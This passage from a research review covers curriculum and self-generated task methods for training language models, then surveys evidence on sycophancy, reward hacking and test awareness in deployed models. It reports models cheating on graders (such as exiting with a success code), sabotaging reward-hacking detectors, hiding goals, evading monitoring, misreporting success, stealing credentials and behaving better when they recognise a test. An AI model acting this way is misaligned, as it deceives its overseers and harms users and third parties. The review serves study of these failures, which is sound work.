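| AIME 2024 | 23.3% | 23.3% | 30.0% |

PCL clearly beat uniform sampling only on Countdown, so aiming for a 50% success rate is not a reliable rule by itself. The curator did much better on Countdown and ARC-1D, but uniform sampling won on MATH500. Gu and colleagues report the gain on AIME as a relative improvement of 28.6%, which amounts to two of the exam's 30 problems. All the scores are the best that each method reached in its first 100 training steps, so they are weak evidence of where longer runs would end up.

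### Adjusting generated environments

A fixed pool eventually runs out of useful problems. Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*, instead wrote 400 environments by hand, each with one program that generates problems at a chosen difficulty and another that checks the answers. Checking an answer can be much easier than solving the problem. In the Sudoku environment, for example, the generator makes a puzzle by blanking out cells in a completed grid, and the checker only has to apply the rules.

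The policy starts at level 0 in every environment. When it solves at least 90% of the problems at its current top level, the system adds a harder level. Once the range of levels reaches a set width, the system also drops the easiest level. Each environment keeps its own range, because level 5 in sorting may be much easier than level 5 in integration.

Zeng and colleagues tested adapting difficulty separately from the choice of environments. They trained four models on 256 environments, and after 400 steps the top difficulty levels ranged from 0 to 12. Fixing the training range at 0 to 20, which covers all of these levels, gave consistently worse results than adapting it. In single environments, the policy stopped learning from a fixed range of easy problems once it had mastered them, and with a very wide range, most attempts went to problems that were too hard.

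The main experiment started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. Another 1,100 GPU hours of training on all 400 environments raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points, compared with 0.49 points from another 3,600 GPU hours on the original dataset. The two runs differed in both the problems and how the system chose them, so much of the gain may come from the new problems. In a second experiment, which started with a model that had not had reinforcement learning, training on the environments beat training on a dataset of 103,000 mathematics problems by about 2 points.

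GenEnv replaces the handwritten generators with a language model. This simulator writes tasks for an agent that uses tools, together with a reference answer or a checker for each task. If the agent's success rate on a batch is p, the simulator earns

exp(−β(p − 0.5)²)

which is highest when the agent succeeds half the time. Here β sets how quickly the reward falls away from that point. The agent trains with GRPO, while the simulator learns to imitate those of its own past tasks that earned the most. The agent's success rate on generated tasks started at 14% and then stayed between about 40% and 60% for most of training.

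With GenEnv, the 7-billion-parameter agent's average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 53.6. The starting model had no comparable training, so other ways of supplying tasks are a fairer baseline. On a function-calling benchmark, GenEnv beat a version with an untrained simulator by 12.3%. It scored 0.458, while an agent trained on 3.3 times as much data, written in advance by the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.438. Targeting therefore seems to help, though by far less than the gain over the starting model suggests, and it requires training and running a second 7-billion-parameter model.

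In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) let the policy redesign its own training environment. The policy, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, has to guide several agents across a grid without collisions or falls into holes. After each round of training, it reads a breakdown of its failures, then sets the share of maps of each size, how many holes they contain, and how often an agent has to wait for another to pass. It can't change the reward or the test problems. The model trained on four H100 GPUs for three rounds of 4,000 two-agent problems and was tested on problems with three to five agents.

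| Who set the generator | 3 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (one random setting throughout) | 40.4% | 26.7% | 15.1% |
| The original model | 45.2% | 27.6% | 16.0% |
| The policy in training | 51.7% | 33.1% | 18.7% |
| The policy in training, given full details of the training algorithm | 38.8% | 24.8% | 14.2% |

The percentages show the share of solutions that were valid. The policy in training assigned only 5% of the problems, and later 3%, to the largest maps because it still failed on most of them. It concentrated on sizes it could only just solve. The original model at first left out the four largest sizes. Chen and colleagues conclude that training improves a model's ability to diagnose its own weaknesses.

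The results also show that this ability is fragile. When the prompt included the training algorithm, the reward formula and the main settings, the policy's choices led to worse results than the random setting did. The random setting is also a weak baseline, because it was a single draw that may have been unlucky.

### Models that pose their own tasks

The most ambitious systems use no human-written problems. In their survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe a progression from people judging individual answers to policies, rewards, tasks and environments that all develop together. They warn that policies, task generators and evaluators can adapt to one another while performance by any independent standard stalls or falls. How well a system resists this depends largely on where its correct answers come from.

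*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gets checkable answers by running code. A model writes a short program and an input, and Python computes the output. The same model must then predict the output from the program and input, find an input that gives a known output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. Before accepting a task, the system checks that the program runs, avoids a list of risky packages and gives the same output twice.

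The model's reward is 1 − p for a task it solves with success rate p, or zero if it always or never succeeds. A task it solves once in eight attempts gives a reward of 0.875, while one it solves half the time gives 0.5. This reward is closer to regret than to learnability, but unlike regret, it doesn't favor impossible tasks, because a task gets no reward unless at least one attempt succeeds.

Absolute Zero training raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's average score in mathematics and programming from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-selected problems scored 48.6. Absolute Zero's lead in programming was only 0.3 points. In mathematics it scored 39.1, compared with 45.8 for the best rival, though it had never trained on a mathematics problem.

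Two other baselines make the gain look smaller. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the ordinary instruction-tuned model of the same size, already scores 46.7, so part of the ten-point rise is probably ability that standard post-training also brings out. On Llama 3.1 8B, Absolute Zero gained 3.2 points, while SimpleRL, which trains on existing mathematics problems, gained 4.5. Among coding models, the gain rose with size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion.

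Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, go further and do without the code executor. One copy of a model, the challenger, writes questions, and another copy, the solver, answers each of them several times. The solver's most common answer becomes the label, and the solver trains to match it. If v is the share of answers that agree with the most common one, the challenger earns

1 − 2|v − ½|

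minus a penalty for repetitive questions. After three rounds, *R-Zero* raised the average mathematics score of Qwen3-4B-Base by 6.49 points. A related 8-billion-parameter model also gained 3.81 points in general reasoning, although the training questions were all about mathematics.

Meanwhile, the accuracy of the labels, as judged by a much stronger model, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% by the third, according to VentureBeat. Huang acknowledged that this is a fundamental problem for models that train themselves.

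The challenger's reward contributes to the decline because it is highest when only half of the solver's answers agree, which is also when a vote is least reliable. Suppose four of eight answers are 12, three are 15 and one is 20, and the right answer is 15. The challenger gets the maximum reward, and the solver learns to answer 12. Training on majority votes makes a model give its most common answer more often. This raises accuracy on questions where that answer is right and lowers it where the answer is wrong, so progress should slow as the questions get harder.

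*Tempo-Zero* (2026) measured this problem on questions about videos whose correct answers were computed by a program. The majority answer was wrong for 56.8% of questions with a 4-billion-parameter model and 48.2% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Keeping only unanimous answers would not have solved the problem, because all eight of the smaller model's attempts agreed on the same wrong answer for 21.3% of questions.

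Several successors change how questions are generated or selected. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) also rewards the challenger for questions on which several versions of the solver disagree. *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026) argues that a solver's uncertainty is an unreliable sign that a question will teach it to use tools. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* shows the challenger a few human examples and trains only on questions of medium difficulty, both human and generated. The human examples can keep the generated questions sensible, but the majority-vote answers can still be wrong.

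Plateaus are common but don't always come early. On tasks like those it trained on, Absolute Zero's 3-billion-parameter model seemed to stop improving after about 200 steps, while the larger models kept improving. *MM-Zero* (2026), which trains models to reason about images, reports that accuracy was still rising after five rounds.

### Checkers, variety and attempts

An unreliable checker is especially harmful when a system selects tasks of medium difficulty, because errors can make a bad task look ideal. Absolute Zero runs each program twice to check that its output isn't random. A program that returns one of two values at random passes this test half the time. The model can then predict the recorded output only half the time, so the task earns a reward even though there is nothing to learn. More runs would catch most such programs.

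A policy can also exploit weak tests, even when the program behind them is sound. When Absolute Zero's model has to write a program that fits a set of examples, it could write one that just lists the examples it has seen. The system therefore shows the model half the examples and tests its program on the rest.

Reliable checkers are hard to write. Zeng and colleagues (2025) tried to have leading language models build environments automatically, but the models' instructions were sometimes ambiguous, their generators were unreliable, and their checkers could not handle the variety of answers a policy gives. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) survey many newer methods for generating environments, including some that start from nothing, in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*. They find that researchers have good ways to test whether an environment is correct, but have paid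 much less attention to measuring its diversity, complexity and resemblance to the real world.

A model trained on a single environment can learn only a narrow skill, even if that environment supplies unlimited problems. Zeng and colleagues trained models on 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments with the same set-up and tested them on 50 others. Models trained on more environments consistently did better. The 103,000 mathematics problems in their comparison took about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU hours to assemble. They describe their own environments as far cheaper, but that leaves out the considerable work of writing 400 of them by hand.

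Systems that pose their own tasks have to keep them varied by other means. Absolute Zero shows the model some of its earlier tasks and prompts it to write different ones. R-Zero's repetition penalty, which *Learning What to Practice* (2026) also uses, groups questions by the word sequences they share. It should catch near-copies but could miss a problem repeated with new names and numbers.

Estimating difficulty also uses up attempts. With eight attempts at a task that the policy solves half the time, the estimated success rate has a standard error of 18 percentage points. Guo and colleagues prove a bound on how often such noise makes the simulator rank two kinds of task in the wrong order. If one kind's success rate is 0.2 further from the target than the other's, about 500 attempts at each are enough to rank them correctly at least 95% of the time. The bound is loose, so fewer attempts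 would usually be enough, but eight are far too few for a fine ranking.

Developers can reduce this computation by sharing information between tasks. RLVE pools results from all problems at the same level of an environment, and chooses the level before the policy generates any answers. The curator learns from the text of problems it has seen. LILO instead reuses its eight attempts for training when it runs with PPO or GRPO, so only the attempts at rejected questions are wasted.

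### Capability and conduct

Nearly all of these results concern capability. The benchmarks test mathematics, programming, puzzles, planning and tool use, and don't measure whether a policy is honest, avoids harm or pursues the intended goal. The closest exception is MM-Zero's gains on tests of hallucination, where a model describes things that aren't in an image.

The experiments show that the choice of tasks can change what a policy learns even when the reward and training algorithm stay the same. A developer could in principle use this to steer any behavior that a program can check, such as whether an agent leaves a protected file alone. None of these studies tried this, and their selection rules would be poorly suited to it.

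Suppose the agent always deletes the protected file in one rare kind of task and never does so elsewhere. Its success rate is 0% on those tasks and 100% on the others, so learnability is zero everywhere. DAPO's filter would discard the tasks that reveal the fault, and Absolute Zero's rule would give no reward for proposing them. A teacher that maximised true regret would choose them, since the agent could have left the file alone. Even then, the agent would learn nothing from eight identical failures under GRPO. The developer would first have to get the agent to leave the file alone in some attempts, for example by fine-tuning it on a few demonstrations.

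A checker also gives no signal about anything it doesn't check. When Zhao and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B with Absolute Zero, the model occasionally wrote reasoning that they found concerning. They called this an "uh-oh moment" and recommended work on safer training. The reward covered only the answer and its format, so it didn't penalize such reasoning.

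## What production training and deployed models show

Evidence from production concerns the systems people use, but it is hard to interpret. Companies disclose only part of how they train their models. A new version also tends to differ from the previous one in data, size, rewards and safety training all at once, so outsiders can rarely tell why its behaviour changed.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it was too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

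OpenAI had trained the model in the usual order, with supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. The reward combined signals for whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, whether they followed the Model Spec (OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave), and whether users liked them. The April update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It also included changes to memory and fresher data.

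Each change looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, suppose the primary signal scores a candid answer 1 and a flattering one 0.6, while the signal from users' clicks scores the candid answer 0.2 and the flattering one 1. The total reward is a weighted average of the two signals. The starting policy gives each answer half the time, and the KL penalty coefficient β is 0.1.

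| Weight on clicks | Reward for candid answer | Reward for flattering answer | Candid answers from the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 83% |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 60% |
| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 31% |

Raising the weight from 0.2 to 0.3 leaves most answers candid, but two increases of that size together make flattery the norm.

OpenAI's tests before release mostly looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its launch process, and it released the update because of the users' response. The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of feedback used to train the update, so a model that had learned to win clicks would do well on it.

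The release reached all users on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI had decided something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It has since promised to block launches over such problems even when A/B tests look good.

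This looks like over-optimisation of human approval in a released product, and it fits the laboratory finding that raters often reward agreement. But OpenAI doesn't report training the same update without the click signal, so it is a plausible guess that the signal contributed. OpenAI also saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases. Yao and colleagues found that models give way to users before any reinforcement learning, so the clicks may have strengthened an existing tendency.

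### What laboratories disclose about their training

For OpenAI, then, human approval was one reward among several by 2025. The company did not publish the weights.

Anthropic puts more emphasis on written principles and AI feedback. When it published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to write training conversations and rank possible answers. This extends the earlier Constitutional AI method. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that one of the constitution's principles is that Claude should behave consistently whether or not it thinks someone is testing it.

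DeepSeek's technical report on V3.2, an open-weight model from December 2025, describes automatically built environments. An AI agent wrote tasks and programs to check the solutions, and made the tasks gradually harder. DeepSeek kept only tasks that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts, which left 4,417 tasks in 1,827 environments. This is a crude way to select by learnability, since it removes tasks the model never solves but not those it always solves.

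Human feedback, AI feedback, written principles and generated environments are all documented in recent training. The companies don't reveal the proportions, so it is impossible to say how much of a model's conduct comes from each. They also give no sign of using a regret-maximising teacher to correct a model's goals rather than improve its skills.

### Reward hacking in production environments

Training on thousands of environments gives a policy thousands of checkers to exploit. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else a model learns when it exploits them. They experimented on real production environments but did not study any model that Anthropic released.

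The researchers started with a pretrained model and told it about ways to cheat on coding tasks, either in the prompt or through further training on synthetic documents. One was to make the program exit with a code that signals success before any test could fail. As expected, the model learned to cheat when they then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's own training that they knew allowed such tricks.

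The model also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious actors and reasoning about harmful goals of its own. When asked a simple question about its goals, it reasoned about hiding them in about half of its responses. When the researchers had it work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code 12% of the time.

Ordinary RLHF safety training with chat-style prompts fixed only part of the problem. Afterwards, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but still misbehaved as an agent. The reward was reasonable, but the training covered too narrow a set of situations to change the model's behavior much elsewhere.

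MacDiarmid and colleagues found three effective remedies. The first was to prevent the model from cheating. The second was to make the prompts in safety training more varied. This is direct evidence that the choice of situations affects a model's conduct as well as its skill, although the researchers chose the prompts themselves. The third was inoculation prompting, where the instructions during training describe cheating as acceptable. The model then cheated in more than 99% of attempts, but its other misconduct fell by 75–90%.

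Inoculation suggests that the harm comes less from the cheating itself than from what cheating implies about the model. In the text a model learns from, people who break one rule often break others. If the instructions allow the cheating, it no longer fits that pattern.

MacDiarmid and colleagues chose exploitable environments and supplied the tricks for exploiting them, so their results don't show how often normal training leads to the same outcome. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes a model that learned to cheat and sometimes found new tricks in new environments. The model mostly just used easy ways to succeed, and it did not become misaligned more broadly.

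Anthropic's larger experiment of August 2026 falls somewhere between the two. The company trained an Opus-class model on 80 production environments it knew were exploitable, and Faisal reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) that the cheating led to more serious misconduct. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The version from before this training never did so. The trained model seemed well behaved in tests with no obvious grader, so tests of that kind would have missed the problem.

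### Does ordinary training teach models to please the grader?

A model that cheats may have learned a few tricks, or it may have learned to work out what its grader rewards and do that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) found a way to measure the second tendency, which they call reward-seeking.

They train two copies of a model on two sets of synthetic documents that describe opposite facts. In the first set, the grader prefers Python code with list comprehensions and OpenAI's leadership prefers for-loops. In the second, the preferences are reversed. Both copies then write code. If the first copy uses comprehensions 80% of the time and the second 30%, the "grader gap" is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that ignored both parties would have a gap of about zero. Using two opposed parties also guards against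 the documents just making one style more familiar.

To check the method, they applied it to two models that had been trained separately to cheat. The gap for gpt-oss-120b was 86 points after that training, up from 33 before it. The gap for Kimi K2.5 changed far less, consistent with its trainers' view that the cheating was less firmly established in that model.

Højmark and colleagues then tested successive versions of a model from an OpenAI o3 training run that focused on capabilities. The grader gap trended upward during training, while the gaps between other pairs, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, stayed close to zero. Late in the run, the model's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it needed the tool to finish the task.

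This is better evidence about causes than a comparison of finished products, since each measurement compares copies of the same model that differ only in the beliefs they were given. But it comes from a single run, and from before any safety training, so we can't infer from it how the released o3 would have scored. Later models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that an internal monitor detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, though a model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it.

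### Current cheating rates

The widest public comparison of finished models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that they stay out of training data. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table combines rates from the tracker with rates Faisal reports.

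| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6–44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences here could be due to chance, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large for that, and it shows that training capable agents doesn't inevitably lead to frequent cheating.

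It is much less clear which training methods explain the low rates. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so a ranking of companies would hide large differences between models from the same company. A low rate could come from environments that are harder to exploit, penalties for cheating, better safety training or inoculation prompting. It could also come from skill, because an agent that can do the task honestly has less to gain from cheating.

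Prompt instructions also affect how often models cheat. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 attempts. With no warning, 37.1% of the apparent successes involved cheating, for example by looking up a published solution. The strictest prompt listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5% without any retraining, though four models cheated more when warned. Some of the cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test infrastructure.

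In other tests, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic, took banned shortcuts, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. When asked afterwards, the models said less than half of the time that taking the shortcuts was wrong. AISI treats the cheating rates it measured as lower bounds because the language model that reviews the transcripts can miss cases. To avoid this problem, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants exploits in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one.

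Agents also behave differently in groups. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. If the cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% still did so if an AI reviewer had rejected it. On new problems, 70% of agents cheated again if they had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. A low cheating rate among agents tested alone may therefore be a poor guide to how often they cheat in a team.

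The best figures on real use come from Zhang (2026), who studied 8,600 sessions with coding agents in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*. Agents severely misrepresented their success in around 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in around 2%, or about 170 sessions for each behaviour. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the tests. Reward Hacking in the Wild collected 3,607 user complaints in *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, of which 6.0% were labelled as reward hacking and 9.1% as sycophancy. The complaints are unverified, and they can't show how often these behaviours occur because nobody knows how many sessions went well.

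### Models that recognise a test

We can generalise from a rate measured in a test only if models behave the same way outside it, and that assumption is becoming harder to defend. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes a quick and "very tentative" experiment with a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding a line to the prompt saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour reduced Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, barely changed, from 57% to 53%.

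Fable 5.2 cheated less than Fable 5.1 even without the added line, which looks like real progress. But it also changed its behaviour when told about the test, so its score on any test it recognises could be too good. peralice picked the most telling comparison from earlier work, so the size of the effect may not be typical.

Anthropic's own audits provide similar evidence. Its investigators linked internal signs of test awareness to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the same underlying model as Fable 5.2), 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. As cheema points out, these figures don't show whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

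Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raises the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company cites incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. In the best known of these, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment in July and attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, *AISN #79*, 2026). The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 keeps the rating at "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

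### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning from human preferences, gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, shortly after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years", and "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

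*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) summarises the worry that training rewards models for high scores instead of teaching them to help people, and that models are learning to game the grading. Christiano also warned that models can notice when they are being tested and already adjust to what they think an evaluator wants, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026).

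The laboratories can answer that cheating is falling, and results from Gray Swan's private scenarios support this, at least for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the interview *Paul Christiano*, Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that better graders and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

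The disagreement is therefore mostly about how to interpret a falling rate of cheating. A policy might cheat less because it no longer pursues reward at the expense of the task, or because it has learned where cheating gets caught. Either would produce the same score on a test that the policy recognises as a test.

The rising grader gap in the o3 run supports Christiano's reading, as does the drop in Fable 5.2's cheating when the model was told about the benchmark. Anthropic's August experiment shows that a model can pass ordinary conduct tests and still attack real-looking targets for a score. However, MacDiarmid and colleagues found remedies that reduced misconduct nobody had directly trained against, which is hard to explain as the model getting better at hiding from a particular grader. They tested those remedies on a model far weaker than today's.

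There is also some evidence that progress on one kind of misconduct doesn't guarantee progress on another. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's table. Two months earlier, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, made unauthorised attacks in simulated tests more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did. To see what the model would attempt, AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks.

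None of these measurements can confirm or refute the forecast of a 50% chance within three years, which also depends on how fast capabilities grow, how well companies protect their models from theft, and whether governments intervene.
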